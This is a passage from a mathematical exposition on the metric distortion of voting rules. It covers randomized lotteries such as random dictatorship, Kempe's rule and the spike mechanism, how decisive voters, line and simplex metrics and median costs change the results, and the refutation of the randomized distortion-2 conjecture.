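3. Voter 1 could be at such a point, and so could voter 3. Changing abc to bac and cab to cba therefore leaves c with probability at least 1/3.
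4. The ballots are now bac, bca and cba. They fit a metric in which voters 1 and 2 are at b and voter 3 is halfway between b and c. The total distance is 1 to b and 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 to c, so the expected total is at least 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 5 = 7/3.

Since 7/3 is about 2.33, no rule that achieves the best known guarantee of 2.1248 can be strategyproof.

### Kempe's rule for few candidates

The "proportional to squares" rule, the best lottery for two candidates, makes a candidate with few supporters much less likely to win. With many candidates, though, it can favour one who is far from most voters. Suppose one of 101 candidates has 10 percent of the first-choice votes and the others have 0.9 percent each. Squaring the vote shares gives the leader a 55 percent chance of winning. If the other 100 candidates and their supporters are all at one point, and the leader's supporters are halfway between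 that point and the leader, the expected total distance is about 10.9 times the minimum.

Kempe therefore uses the proportional-to-squares rule only with probability 1/(m − 1), where m is the number of candidates, and random dictatorship otherwise. The distortion of this combined rule is at most 3 − 2/m.

The proof reuses the two inequalities from the proof for random dictatorship. Let ν(c) be the fraction of voters who rank c first, and let q(c) be the probability that a rule elects c. The expected extra cost is at most n times the sum of q(c)(1 − ν(c))d(a, c), and cost(a) is at least n/2 times the sum of ν(c)d(a, c). Comparing these sums term by term gives

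$$\text{distortion}\ \le\ 1+2\max_c\ q(c)\,\frac{1-\nu(c)}{\nu(c)}$$

where only candidates with first-choice votes count. For random dictatorship, q(c) = ν(c), so the quantity to maximize is 1 − ν(c), which is close to 1 for a candidate with few supporters. In Kempe's rule, the squares part elects c with probability ν(c)² divided by the sum of all the squared fractions. That sum is at least 1/m, so this probability is at most m·ν(c)². Writing ν for ν(c), we get

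$$q(c)\,\frac{1-\nu}{\nu}\ \le\ \frac{(1-\nu)(m-2+m\nu)}{m-1}\ \le\ 1-\frac1m$$

The middle expression is a quadratic in ν that peaks at ν = 1/m, where it equals 1 − 1/m. The distortion is therefore at most 1 + 2(1 − 1/m) = 3 − 2/m.

This guarantee doesn't depend on the number of voters, but its advantage over 3 shrinks as the number of candidates grows.

| Election | Random dictatorship, 3 − 2/n | Kempe's rule, 3 − 2/m |
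|---|---|---|
| 10 voters, 50 candidates | 2.8 | 2.96 |
| 100 voters, 5 candidates | 2.98 | 2.6 |
| 1,000,000 voters, 3 candidates | 2.999998 | 2.33 |
| 1,000,000 voters, 1,000 candidates | 2.999998 | 2.998 |

Kempe's rule has a much better guarantee than random dictatorship when a large electorate chooses among three candidates, but a worse one when a small committee chooses among 50 proposals.

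The squares also let voters gain by misreporting. Suppose 21 voters choose among three candidates, and a and b have ten first-choice votes each. The last voter likes c best, likes b almost as much, and is very far from a. If she votes for c, Kempe's rule elects a with probability 0.487. If she votes for b, that probability falls to 0.464, and she loses almost nothing by giving up c's chance of winning. Under random dictatorship, a's chance would be 10/21 either way.

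Gkatzelis and colleagues also reach 3 − 2/m with a lottery that uses only voters' first choices, and no such lottery can do better. A lottery must therefore use more than first choices to keep its guarantee a fixed distance below 3 for any number of voters and candidates.

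## How large is the gain for special metrics and for the median cost?

A guarantee for every metric also covers metrics that rarely describe a real election. An organizer may know that the voters have clear favourites, or that the candidates differ only along a left–right line. Anshelevich and Postl worked out how much a lottery gains in several such settings. They also studied the median voter's distance in place of the total distance. The table gives the main results. Its first row comes from the list of bounds in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*.

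| Setting | Best deterministic guarantee | Guarantee of a known lottery | No lottery can guarantee less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any metric, total distance | 3 | 2.1248 | 2.1126 |
| Line, total distance | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Candidates all equally far apart, total distance | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Any metric, median distance | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Line, median distance | 3 | 3 | 3 |

### Voters with a clear favourite

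In the worst cases so far, many voters are almost indifferent between their first choice and another candidate. Anshelevich and Postl call a voter α-decisive, for some α between 0 and 1, if her distance to her first choice is at most α times her distance to her second choice. A metric is α-decisive if every voter is. Every metric is 1-decisive. In a 1/2-decisive metric, every voter is at least twice as far from her second choice as from her first, and in a 0-decisive metric, every voter is located at her first choice.

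The tied election again gives the lower bounds. Put candidates a and b one unit apart, with half of the voters preferring each. The supporters of a are at a. The supporters of b are as close to a as decisiveness allows, at distance α/(1 + α) from b and 1/(1 + α) from a. The average costs are

$$\text{cost}(a)=\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha},\qquad \text{cost}(b)=\frac12\Big(1+\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\Big)=\frac12\cdot\frac{1+2\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

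so electing b costs 1 + 2α times as much as electing a. In the mirror image of this metric, a costs 1 + 2α times as much as b. A deterministic rule therefore has distortion at least 1 + 2α. A fair coin has an expected ratio of (1 + 1 + 2α)/2 = 1 + α in both metrics, and any other lottery does worse in one of them. No randomized rule can guarantee less than 1 + α.

For upper bounds, decisiveness sharpens the half-distance inequality. If voter v ranks c first and a is another candidate, then d(v, c) ≤ α·d(v, a), so

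$$d(a,c)\ \le\ d(v,a)+d(v,c)\ \le\ (1+\alpha)\,d(v,a)$$

and v is at least d(a, c)/(1 + α) from a. She also saves at least (1 − α)·d(v, a) when c wins instead of a. Let a be the best candidate, ν(c) the fraction of voters who rank c first, and q(c) the probability that the rule elects c. Repeating the proof for random dictatorship with these stronger inequalities gives

$$\text{distortion}\ \le\ 1+\frac{\sum_c q(c)\,\big(1+\alpha-2\nu(c)\big)\,d(a,c)}{\sum_c \nu(c)\,d(a,c)}$$

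Random dictatorship has q(c) = ν(c), and any candidate it can elect has ν(c) ≥ 1/n. Its distortion is therefore at most 2 + α − 2/n, which is 3 − 2/n when α = 1 and 2 − 2/n when α = 0.

The inequality also suggests a better lottery. If q(c) is proportional to ν(c)/(1 + α − 2ν(c)), the awkward factor in the numerator cancels. This is SmartDictatorship, the rule of Gkatzelis and colleagues. After the cancellation, the bound is

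$$1+\frac{1}{\sum_c \frac{\nu(c)}{1+\alpha-2\nu(c)}}\ \le\ 2+\alpha-\frac2m$$

because the sum is smallest when all m candidates have equal support. If some candidate has ν(c) ≥ (1 + α)/2, the formula no longer gives a valid probability. But the same inequalities then show that c is optimal, so the rule elects c outright.

With two candidates, the guarantee is 1 + α, which matches the lower bound. SmartDictatorship then coincides with Anshelevich and Postl's earlier "generalized proportional to squares" rule, except that their formula gives the weaker candidate a negative probability when the stronger one has more than (1 + α)/2 of the votes. In a 60/40 split with α = 1/2, the weaker candidate wins with probability 0.22, compared with 0.31 under the ordinary proportional to squares rule, and the guarantee improves from 1.54 to 1.39. Unlike random dictatorship, SmartDictatorship requires the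 organizer to know α.

Deterministic rules benefit from decisiveness too. In the proof for Plurality Matching, the distance from a to a voter's first choice is now at most 1 + α times her distance from a, rather than twice, so the bound falls from 3 to 2 + α. Gkatzelis and colleagues proved that for an even number m of candidates no deterministic rule can get below 2 + α − 2(1 − α)/m. SmartDictatorship is below this limit for every α above 0, but only by 2α/m. With many candidates, neither it nor random dictatorship is much better than Plurality Matching.

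Lotteries that use more of the rankings can do better than 2 + α. A rule that guarantees a distortion of at most 2.1248 for every metric keeps that guarantee when voters are decisive, so it improves on 2 + α whenever α is above about 0.125. No lottery can achieve the lower bound of 1 + α with many candidates, since Gkatzelis and colleagues also showed that every lottery's distortion is then at least about (3 + α)/2.

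Deterministic rules lose the benefit of decisiveness if they must elect a Condorcet winner whenever one exists. Gkatzelis and colleagues proved that the distortion of such rules approaches 3 as the number of candidates grows, whatever α is. For example, suppose 3 voters are at candidate a and 100 are at candidate b, two units away. Another 100 candidates are each midway between a and b, two units from one another, and each has one voter at the same point. If these 100 voters narrowly prefer a to b, then a is the Condorcet winner, beating b by 103 to 100 and each of the others by 102 to 101. But the total distance is 300 to a and only 106 to b, a ratio of 2.83, even though every voter is at her first choice.

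### Committees that elect one of their own members

The case α = 0 includes peer selection, in which the voters are the candidates and everyone ranks herself first. Suppose ten committee members elect a chair, and each ranks the other four members of her own faction above the five members of the other faction. One metric consistent with these rankings puts the members of one faction at the same point and each member of the other one unit from everybody else. Electing someone from the scattered faction gives a total distance of 9, and electing someone from the united one gives 5. The ballots don't show which faction is scattered, so a deterministic rule can elect one of its members, for a ratio of 9/5 = 1.8. Drawing a member at random gives an expected ratio of 1.4.

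Random dictatorship has a different worst case, in which nine of ten members are at one point and the tenth is one unit away. The expected total is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 times the minimum. Its guarantee for ten members is therefore 1.8, the same as the limit for deterministic rules. Gkatzelis and colleagues left open in 2020 whether any lottery can beat the deterministic rules when α = 0.

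Peer selection is a stronger condition than decisiveness, because voters can all be at candidates without the two groups being the same. *Metric Distortion in Peer Selection* (Cembrano and Shahkarami, 2025) studies committees whose members are on a line. The rankings reveal the complete order of the members, so a deterministic rule can choose the median member as chair. This choice is optimal because the median member has the smallest total distance to the others, so a lottery cannot improve on it. The paper also considers electing k members when each voter's cost is her total distance to them. Choosing the k middle members has a distortion close to 1 when k is small compared with the size of the group, and the distortion rises towards 2 as k approaches the size of the group.

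### Voters and candidates on a line

Even when all voters and candidates are on a line, the best deterministic rule has a distortion of 3 if the list of candidates is fixed. If every point on the line were available, the median voter's location would be optimal. With few candidates, however, the median voter may be between two of them, and the rankings don't reveal how close she is to either. Choosing a Condorcet winner, which always exists on a line, up to ties, guarantees a distortion of at most 3. No deterministic rule can do better, because the points in the tied election are all on a line and its lower bound of 3 therefore still applies.

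Anshelevich and Postl's lottery achieves 2 on a line, or 1 + α with decisive voters. It narrows the possible optima down to two candidates and then applies the generalized squares rule:

1. Work out the left-to-right order of the voters, and of the candidates between the outermost first choices, from the rankings. A method that the paper takes from Elkind and Faliszewski does this, up to reversing the line and swapping voters with identical ballots.
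2. Find the median voter and call her first choice x. Call its neighbours y on the left and z on the right.
3. Count the voters who prefer y to x and those who prefer z to x. Discard the neighbour with the smaller count. If the counts are equal, elect x.
4. Otherwise, use the squares rule on x and the remaining neighbour, counting the votes in a head-to-head contest between them.

The best candidate must be x, y or z. Suppose x is to the left of the median voter. Then at least half of the voters are to the right of x. If a candidate further left won instead of x, each of these voters would be farther from the winner by the full distance between that candidate and x, and no other voter would be closer by more than that distance. So no candidate to the left of x can be better. Since x is the median voter's first choice, z must be on her other side, and the same argument rules out everything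 to the right of z, leaving x and z. If x is to her right, the mirrored argument leaves x and y. We can't tell from the ballots which case applies, so all three remain possible at this stage.

The counts in step 3 eliminate one of them. Suppose at least as many voters prefer z to x as prefer y to x. Everyone who prefers z to x is to the right of x, and so is farther from y than from x by exactly d(x, y). Everyone who prefers y to x gains at most d(x, y) if y wins, and the remaining voters gain nothing. Hence

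$$\text{cost}(x)\ \le\ \text{cost}(y)+\big(\#\{y\text{ over }x\}-\#\{z\text{ over }x\}\big)\,d(x,y)\ \le\ \text{cost}(y)$$

and y can be discarded safely. Now one of x and z is the best candidate in the whole election. For α = 1 the two-candidate analysis applies unchanged, because the half-distance bound needs only the head-to-head preferences. The squares rule therefore stays within a factor of 2.

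For smaller α, we must also consider voters who prefer z to x but have another favourite, because decisiveness concerns only first choices. On a line, such a voter must be beyond z, since she would rank z first if she were between x and z. She is closer to z than to x by the full distance d(x, z), which lowers the ratio further if x is best and z wins. The same holds with x and z exchanged. The worst case therefore has no such voters, and the guarantee is again 1 + α.

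In the library election, the ballots were abc (twice), bac, bca and cba. The voters are already in order, and the median voter, voter 3, ranks b first. Two voters prefer a to b and only one prefers c to b, so the rule discards c. Since b beats a by 3 to 2, the squares rule elects a with probability 4/13 and b with probability 9/13. The guarantee is 1/(0.4² + 0.6²), or about 1.92, compared with 2.33 for electing b outright.

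#### A truthful alternative

The squares lottery on the line is not strategyproof. Feldman and colleagues achieve the same factor of 2 with a strategyproof rule that asks only for first choices and the order of the candidates. Their "spike" mechanism lines up the first-choice votes from left to right and draws one of them, with higher probabilities near the middle. The chance that the winner is among the candidates who together hold the leftmost t of the n votes is

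$$F(t)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{t}{2(n-t)} & \text{if } t\le n/2\\[2ex] \dfrac32-\dfrac{n}{2t} & \text{if } t>n/2\end{cases}$$

The mechanism is a compromise between two rules with distortion 3. Electing the median voter's favorite candidate performs badly when that voter is nearly indifferent, while random dictatorship performs badly when a voter at one end of the line is nearly indifferent. Restricting voters and candidates to a line doesn't improve random dictatorship's guarantee. The spike gives the median vote only part of the probability and the outermost votes less than 1/n each.

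It is strategyproof because the probability attached to each position is fixed in advance. Suppose the draw picks the third vote from the left. If that vote is for a candidate to the left of voter v's favourite, v can move the result only further left by voting for someone else. Likewise, if it is for a candidate to the right of v's favourite, v can move the result only further right.

Feldman and colleagues prove the factor of 2 by first moving all voters as close to the best candidate as their votes allow, which cannot lower the ratio. They then repeatedly move the outermost group of voters inward to join the next group, and show that if the ratio is at most 2 after such a move, it was also at most 2 before. This leaves at most three candidates with votes, and a direct calculation shows that the ratio is then at most 2.

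For the library, the spike elects a, b and c with probabilities 1/3, 13/24 and 1/8. The table shows how the rules do in the three metrics used earlier.

| Rule | Sites at 0, 4, 10 | Sites at 0, 4, 4 | Sites at 0, 4, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median vote (elects b) | 1 | 2.33 | 1 |
| Squares rule on a and b | 1.13 | 1.92 | 1.62 |
| Spike | 1.29 | 1.89 | 2 |
| Random dictatorship | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.33 |

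On a line, the spike mechanism achieves the best guarantee possible for a strategyproof lottery. Feldman and colleagues proved that even if voters report their exact positions, no strategyproof rule can guarantee a distortion below 2 with a lottery, or below 3 without one.

### More than one dimension

On a line, lotteries reach the lower bound of 2 with any number of candidates. Charikar and Ramakrishnan proved that this is impossible for general metrics with three or more candidates. The plane and higher-dimensional Euclidean spaces lie between these cases. They contain lines, so the lower bounds of 3 for deterministic rules and 2 for lotteries still hold, and a lottery that guarantees 2.1248 for all metrics guarantees it there too. The optimum for unrestricted lotteries in the plane is therefore between 2 and 2.1248. The stronger lower bound for general metrics may not apply in the plane,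 because the metrics used to prove it need not fit there.

Feldman and colleagues showed that in d dimensions, any strategyproof lottery based on first choices has distortion at least 3 − 2/(d + 1). This bound is 2 on a line, 7/3 in the plane and 5/2 in three dimensions, and it approaches random dictatorship's 3 as d grows. The proof extends the earlier argument for 7/3 to d + 1 candidates, all equally far apart, with one vote each. Some candidate wins with probability at least 1/(d + 1) even when its total distance is 2d + 1 times the minimum.

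Low dimension does not help many well-known deterministic rules much either, because the examples on which they do badly already exist in low-dimensional spaces, as *Dimensionality, Coordination, and Robustness in Voting* (2021) points out.

### Candidates drawn from the electorate

Randomness can also enter through the choice of candidates. Cheng, Dughmi and Kempe (2017), in *Of the People*, drew two candidates independently from the population of voters and let a majority vote decide between them. They then averaged the ratio of the winner's cost to the better candidate's cost over these random draws.

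On a line, this average is at most 4 − 2√2, about 1.17, although the ratio for a fixed pair of candidates can be 3. In the worst case, just under half of the population is at −1, about 29 percent is slightly to the right of 0, and 21 percent is at 1. Majority rule makes the worse choice only when a candidate from −1 faces one from 1. Voters split almost evenly between them, and the candidate at 1 wins despite having 1.83 times the other's cost. This pairing occurs 21 percent of the time, so the average is 1 + 0.21 × 0.83, or about 1.17. A bad winner becomes more likely to run only if more voters share that candidate's position, which also makes the candidate a better choice.

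In general metrics, the worst average is between 1.5 and 2 − 1/652. The example for 1.5 resembles the committee with two factions. Just under half of the population is at one point, and the rest are scattered, each about one unit from everyone else. If the candidates come from a different population than the voters, the bound is 2, even on a line. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the improvement depends on the candidates being representative as well as independently drawn.

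These averages compare the winner only with the other candidate on the ballot, and the pair is drawn at random rather than chosen by an adversary, so they are not distortions in the usual sense. Still, they show that a deterministic rule can do well on average when the field of candidates resembles the electorate.

### Candidates who are all equally far apart

In another of Anshelevich and Postl's settings, every two candidates are one unit apart and no voter is more than one unit from any candidate. This holds when the candidates are the corners of a regular simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional analogue) and the voters are inside it. The setting describes choices among unrelated options, such as improving the roads in New York, California or Texas. A resident who drives in only one state regards the other two projects as equally useless.

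First choices are very informative here. Take α = 1, and let x and y be the fractions of voters who rank the best candidate a and another candidate c first. Everyone who does not rank a first is at least 1/2 from a, and nobody is more than 1 from c. Since c's supporters are no farther from c than from a, this gives

$$\frac{\text{cost}(c)}{\text{cost}(a)}\ \le\ \frac{2-y}{1-x}$$

Plurality elects a candidate with y ≥ x, so x is at most 1/2 and the ratio is at most 1 + 1/(1 − x) ≤ 3. In general, plurality's distortion can grow with the number of candidates, but here no deterministic rule does better.

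The squares rule guarantees 2. To check this, insert its probabilities into the bound and multiply out. Using the fact that the other candidates' shares add up to 1 − x, the claim reduces to

$$\sum_{c\ne a} y_c\,(x-y_c)^2\ \ge\ 0$$

where y_c is the share of candidate c, and this is always true. The squares rule's bad case in general metrics, a cluster of small candidates far from a larger one, cannot arise here.

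With decisive voters, plurality guarantees 1 + 2α and the squares rule guarantees

$$\frac{1+\alpha+\sqrt2\,\sqrt{\alpha^2+1}}{2}$$

Setting the two equal gives 7α² + 6α − 1 = 0, whose only positive solution is α = 1/7.

| α | Plurality | Squares rule | No lottery can guarantee less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.21 | 1 |
| 1/7 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.14 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1.54 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

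When voters are very decisive, plurality has the better guarantee. At α = 0, every voter is at her favourite and all other candidates are one unit away, so the plurality winner is optimal and giving any probability to another candidate raises the expected cost unless the two are tied. When α is above 1/7, many voters may prefer their favourite only weakly, which makes it worthwhile to spread the probability over several candidates. Anshelevich and Postl suspected that a version of the squares rule adjusted for α would achieve a distortion of 1 + α with any number of candidates.

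### Minimizing the median distance

The total distance can depend heavily on a few voters who are far from every candidate. A candidate's median cost is instead the median voter's distance, meaning the smallest radius around the candidate that contains more than half of the voters. A lottery's median cost is the expected value of this radius.

If candidate b beats or ties a in a pairwise vote, b's median distance is at most three times a's. Let r be the median distance of a. More than half of the voters are within r of a, and at least half prefer b to a, so at least one voter is in both groups. That voter is also within r of b, so a and b are at most 2r apart. Everyone within r of a is therefore within 3r of b.

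Suppose b beats c, c beats a, and a has median cost r. Then b has median cost at most 5r. Since c beats a, c is within 2r of a. Some voter within r of a prefers b to c. That voter is within 3r of c and therefore within 3r of b, so a and b are at most 4r apart, and everyone within r of a is within 5r of b. Any candidate in the uncovered set beats every other candidate directly or through such a chain, up to ties, so electing one guarantees a median cost within a factor of 5 of the best possible. Copeland's rule always elects one, and Anshelevich and colleagues showed in 2015 that no deterministic rule can guarantee a smaller factor.

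#### Why random dictatorship fails

Suppose nine of ten voters prefer b to a. All nine may be at b, with the tenth at a, so that the median distance is 0 for b and 1 for a. Random dictatorship elects a with probability 1/10, so its expected cost is 0.1, while the best possible cost is 0. Moving the points slightly can make the best cost positive and the ratio of expected to best cost as large as we like. The squares rule has the same problem, since it elects a with probability 1/82. A small chance of a bad winner did limited harm under total distance because the tenth voter's distance from b kept the optimal cost above zero, but that distance doesn't affect the median.

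Any rule with a finite guarantee must therefore elect b with certainty on these ballots, which leads to a lower bound of 3 for every lottery. Suppose b is at 0 and a is at 1 on a line, with five voters just left of 1/2, one at 3/2, and four far away on the left. Nine voters still prefer b. The six voters nearest to a are within about 1/2 of it, but the sixth-nearest voter to b is 3/2 away.

#### The Uncovered Set Min-Cover lottery

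Anshelevich and Postl's lottery lowers the guarantee from 5 to 4 by mixing candidates from the uncovered set. If *a* is the best candidate, a winner who beats *a* has at most three times the cost of *a*, while a winner who loses to *a* can have up to five times that cost. The lottery should therefore give a total probability of at most 1/2 to the candidates whom *a* beats. This must hold for every candidate, because the best one can't be identified from the rankings alone.

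Let U be the uncovered set, with any pairwise ties broken arbitrarily, and p(c) the probability of electing c. The rule solves the linear program

$$\begin{aligned}\text{minimize}\quad & t\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{c\in U:\ b\text{ beats }c} p(c)\ \le\ t\quad\text{for every } b\in U\\ & \sum_{c\in U}p(c)=1,\qquad p(c)\ge 0\end{aligned}$$

By linear-programming duality, the smallest possible t equals the largest s for which there is a second lottery w over U such that a random draw from w beats each candidate in U with probability at least s. Suppose s were above 1/2, and draw two candidates independently from w. Each would then beat the other with probability above 1/2, which is impossible because at most one of them can win. Hence the smallest possible t is at most 1/2.

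Even if the best candidate is outside U, it cannot beat candidates who together hold more than half of the probability. If it did, then by the definition of the uncovered set, some other candidate would beat both it and everyone it beats, and so would also beat candidates holding more than half of the probability. Repeating this step eventually leads to a candidate inside U, which contradicts the bound on t.

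Whichever candidate is best, the winner's cost is therefore at most three times that candidate's cost with probability at least 1/2, and at most five times otherwise. The expected ratio is thus at most (5 + 3)/2 = 4.

With a cycle of three candidates, the program gives each a probability of 1/3. Whichever is best, one of the others beats it and one loses to it, so the guarantee is (1 + 3 + 5)/3 = 3. With five candidates who each beat two others in a rotating pattern, equal probabilities give (1 + 2 × 3 + 2 × 5)/5 = 3.4. The bound for such patterns approaches 4 as the number of candidates grows. Anshelevich and Postl left open where the optimum lies between this upper bound and the lower bound of 3.

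The gain comes entirely from cycles. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of the uncovered set, and the lottery elects it with certainty. On a line there is always a Condorcet winner, up to ties. The example for the lower bound of 3 is also on a line, so a lottery cannot improve on electing the Condorcet winner there. A lottery isn't needed to do well when the candidates are equidistant either, because any rule that elects a candidate with more than half of the first-choice votes, when there is one, then has a median distortion of at most 1 + α.

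### Other ways to add up costs

A lottery's advantage also depends on how much weight large losses receive. *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016) considers the square of the total distance. Suppose 99 voters are at one candidate and one voter is at another, one unit away. The squared totals are 1 for the first candidate and 9,801 for the second. Random dictatorship elects the second candidate one time in 100, so its expected squared total is 0.99 + 98.01 = 99 times the minimum. This ratio grows without limit as the majority grows, because squaring gives the unlikely bad outcome much more weight. A deterministic rule with distortion 3 has a squared total at most 3² = 9 times the minimum.

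The fairness ratio instead compares the sum of the k largest voter distances to the winner with the lowest such sum for any candidate, and takes the largest ratio over all k. When k is the number of voters, this is the ordinary comparison of total distance, and when k = 1, only the largest distance counts. The same paper proves that random dictatorship has a fairness ratio of at most 3 in expectation. Cembrano and Shahkarami credit Gkatzelis and colleagues with a deterministic guarantee of 3 for this measure as well, so random dictatorship offers no improvement. *Relating Metric Distortion and Fairness of Social Choice Rules* (2018) showed that a rule's fairness ratio exceeds its distortion by at most 2. Munagala and Wang's rule improved on Copeland's distortion of 5 by achieving 4.236, but they found that it gave no better fairness bound.

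For the largest distance alone, a deterministic rule can gain surprisingly little from electing more winners. *Bi-Criteria Metric Distortion* (2024) compares a committee with the single best candidate, and shows that in the plane no deterministic rule can guarantee less than 3 even if it may choose all but one of the candidates. Peer selection is again easier. If the winner w is also a voter and a is the best candidate, then for every voter v

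$$d(v,w)\ \le\ d(v,a)+d(a,w)$$

and both terms on the right are distances from a voter to a. Neither exceeds the largest distance under a, so every possible winner is within a factor of 2 of the best one.

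## Why can no randomized rule guarantee 2?

In some elections, every lottery has a distortion above 2. Until 2021, many researchers expected some randomized rule to guarantee a distortion of at most 2, as Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala conjectured in *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules*. They also conjectured that some deterministic rule guarantees at most 3.

Simple cases gave researchers good reason to expect that a randomized rule could guarantee 2. Lotteries achieve 2 with two candidates, and with any number of candidates on a line. A uniform draw also achieves exactly 2 in the three-voter cycle with ballots abc, bca and cab. In the worst metric for electing a, the total distances to a, b and c are 6, 4 and 2. Electing a therefore gives three times the minimum total distance, while the uniform draw gives an average of 4, twice the minimum. Gkatzelis and colleagues proved the deterministic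 half of the conjecture in 2020, and a 2021 survey by Anshelevich and colleagues listed the best randomized guarantee as a major open question. In November 2021, two pairs of researchers independently refuted the randomized half.

### Finding the best lottery for one election

A voting rule can choose a lottery separately for each set of ballots, so the conjecture is equivalent to the claim that every election has a lottery with distortion at most 2. A single election in which every lottery has distortion above 2 would refute it.

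Pulyassary and Swamy (2021), in *On the Randomized Metric Distortion Conjecture*, compute the best lottery with a linear program, which optimizes a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. They start with the opponent's problem. Fix a lottery q and a candidate o that is supposed to be the best. The opponent chooses the distances to

$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximize}\quad & \sum_c q(c)\,\text{cost}_d(c)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \text{cost}_d(o)\le 1,\quad d \text{ a metric consistent with the rankings}\end{aligned}$$

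Consistency and the triangle inequality are linear in the distances, so this is a linear program. Solving it once for each candidate o and taking the largest optimal value gives the distortion of q on this election.

To find the best q, we minimize that largest answer. Every linear program that maximizes has a dual, a minimization with the same optimal value. Replacing each of the opponent's problems with its dual gives a single linear program that minimizes over q and the dual variables. An earlier method by Goel and his coauthors solves a polynomial number of linear programs, but Pulyassary and Swamy need only this one.

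The dual of this combined program proves that no lottery can do better. A dual solution consists of one metric for each candidate o, with o as the supposed best candidate in that metric. The metrics are all consistent with the ballots and scaled so that the costs of the supposed best candidates, each measured in its own metric, add up to at most 1. If every candidate's costs across these metrics add up to at least φ, then so do every lottery's expected costs. In at least one metric, the lottery's expected cost is therefore at least φ times the cost of the supposed best candidate.

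Their counterexample has seven voters and seven candidates:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | c, e, b, a, f, g, d |
| 4, 5, 6 | d, g, f, a, e, b, c |
| 7 | b, a, f, g, e, c, d |

The best lottery elects c with probability 0.388, d with 0.291, b with 0.122 and e with 0.108, and divides the rest among a, f and g. Its distortion is 2.0632. About a fifth of the probability goes to candidates whom nobody ranks first.

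### Biased metrics

A linear program analyzes only one election at a time. Finding the worst elections is easier if we know which metrics can be worst for a lottery. With n voters and m candidates, the opponent chooses nm distances between voters and candidates, but Charikar and Ramakrishnan showed that m numbers are enough to describe a worst-case metric.

Let o be the best candidate, and write ρ(c) for the distance from o to candidate c, so ρ(o) = 0. Once these distances are fixed, a single choice of all the others is worst for every lottery. Charikar and Ramakrishnan call it the biased metric for ρ. In the notation of Cai and colleagues, it is

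$$\begin{aligned} d(v,o)&=\tfrac12\max_{c\,\succeq_v\,c'}\big(\rho(c)-\rho(c')\big)\\ d(v,b)&=d(v,o)+\min_{c\,\preceq_v\,b}\rho(c)\end{aligned}$$

where c ⪰ᵥ c′ means that voter v ranks c above c′ or that they are the same candidate. To apply the first formula, look at the pairs in which v prefers the candidate farther from o, and find the pair with the largest difference in ρ. The voter's distance from o is half that difference. By the second formula, her extra distance to b is the smallest value of ρ among b and all the candidates she ranks below b.

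Both formulas are limits that the triangle inequality imposes on every consistent metric with the same ρ. If v ranks c above c′, then

$$\rho(c)\le d(v,o)+d(v,c)\le d(v,o)+d(v,c')\le 2\,d(v,o)+\rho(c')$$

so v cannot be closer to o than the first formula allows. If v ranks c below b, then d(v, b) ≤ d(v, c) ≤ d(v, o) + ρ(c), so her extra distance to b cannot exceed the second formula.

A lottery's cost ratio is 1 plus its expected extra cost divided by the cost of o. Replacing any metric with the biased metric for the same ρ cannot lower the extra cost or raise the cost of o, so it cannot lower the ratio.

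We still have to check that the formulas define a consistent metric. Moving b up a voter's ranking adds candidates to the minimum in the second formula, so a voter is never farther from a candidate she ranks higher. For the triangle inequality, it is enough to show that d(v, b) ≤ d(v, c) + d(w, c) + d(w, b) for all voters v and w and candidates b and c. Let e be the candidate that attains the minimum for w and b, so that d(w, b) = d(w, o) + ρ(e). The first formula gives 2d(w, o) ≥ ρ(b) − ρ(e), and no voter is closer to c than to o. Hence

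$$d(v,c)+d(w,c)+d(w,b)\ \ge\ d(v,o)+2\,d(w,o)+\rho(e)\ \ge\ d(v,o)+\rho(b)\ \ge\ d(v,b)$$

#### A test for any lottery

For a lottery D, let Lᵥ be voter v's expected extra distance in the biased metric, and let Rᵥ be twice her distance from o:

$$L_v=\mathbb{E}_{b\sim D}\Big[\min_{c\,\preceq_v\,b}\rho(c)\Big],\qquad R_v=\max_{c\,\succeq_v\,c'}\big(\rho(c)-\rho(c')\big)$$

The average cost of o is half the average of Rᵥ. A lottery therefore has distortion at most 1 + 2λ exactly when

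$$\mathbb{E}_v[L_v]\ \le\ \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_v[R_v]$$

for every ρ that is nonnegative and equals 0 for at least one candidate. For the guarantee of 2.1248, for example, λ is 0.5624.

This test replaces a check over all consistent metrics with one inequality in m numbers. Charikar and Ramakrishnan used a relaxed version of it for elections with more than three candidates. Charikar and colleagues later used the exact version, which also gave them short proofs of many older bounds.

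#### The library election again

The ballots in the library election were abc (voters 1 and 2), bac (voter 3), bca (voter 4) and cba (voter 5). Suppose site a is the best, b is 4 km from it and c is 6 km from it, so ρ(a) = 0, ρ(b) = 4 and ρ(c) = 6.

Voter 4 prefers both b and c to a. The larger difference in ρ is 6, between c and a, so R₄ = 6 and she is 3 km from a. She ranks a last, so the minimum in the second formula is 0 for every site, and all three sites are 3 km from her. Voter 3 prefers b to a, so R₃ = 4 and she is 2 km from a. She ranks c last, so c is 2 + 6 = 8 km from her.

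| Voter | Ranking | Rᵥ | Distance to a | Distance to b | Distance to c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | a, b, c | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | b, a, c | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | b, c, a | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | c, b, a | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 16 | 8 | 16 | 26 |

The earlier lottery elects a with probability 2/5 and b with probability 3/5. Only voters 1 and 2 have a positive Lᵥ, which is 3/5 × 4 = 2.4 for each. The total is 4.8, so the cost ratio in this metric is 1 + 2 × 4.8/16 = 1.6.

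### A counterexample with three candidates

Charikar and Ramakrishnan's lower bound uses only the simplest biased metrics, in which one candidate i is the best and every other candidate is at distance 2 from i. Voters who rank i first are at distance 0 from i, and all other voters are at distance 1. A voter who prefers j to i is at distance 1 from both, while a voter who prefers i to j is 2 units farther from j than from i. All distances between voters and candidates are therefore 0, 1, 2 or 3. The two metrics in the tied election are of this kind.

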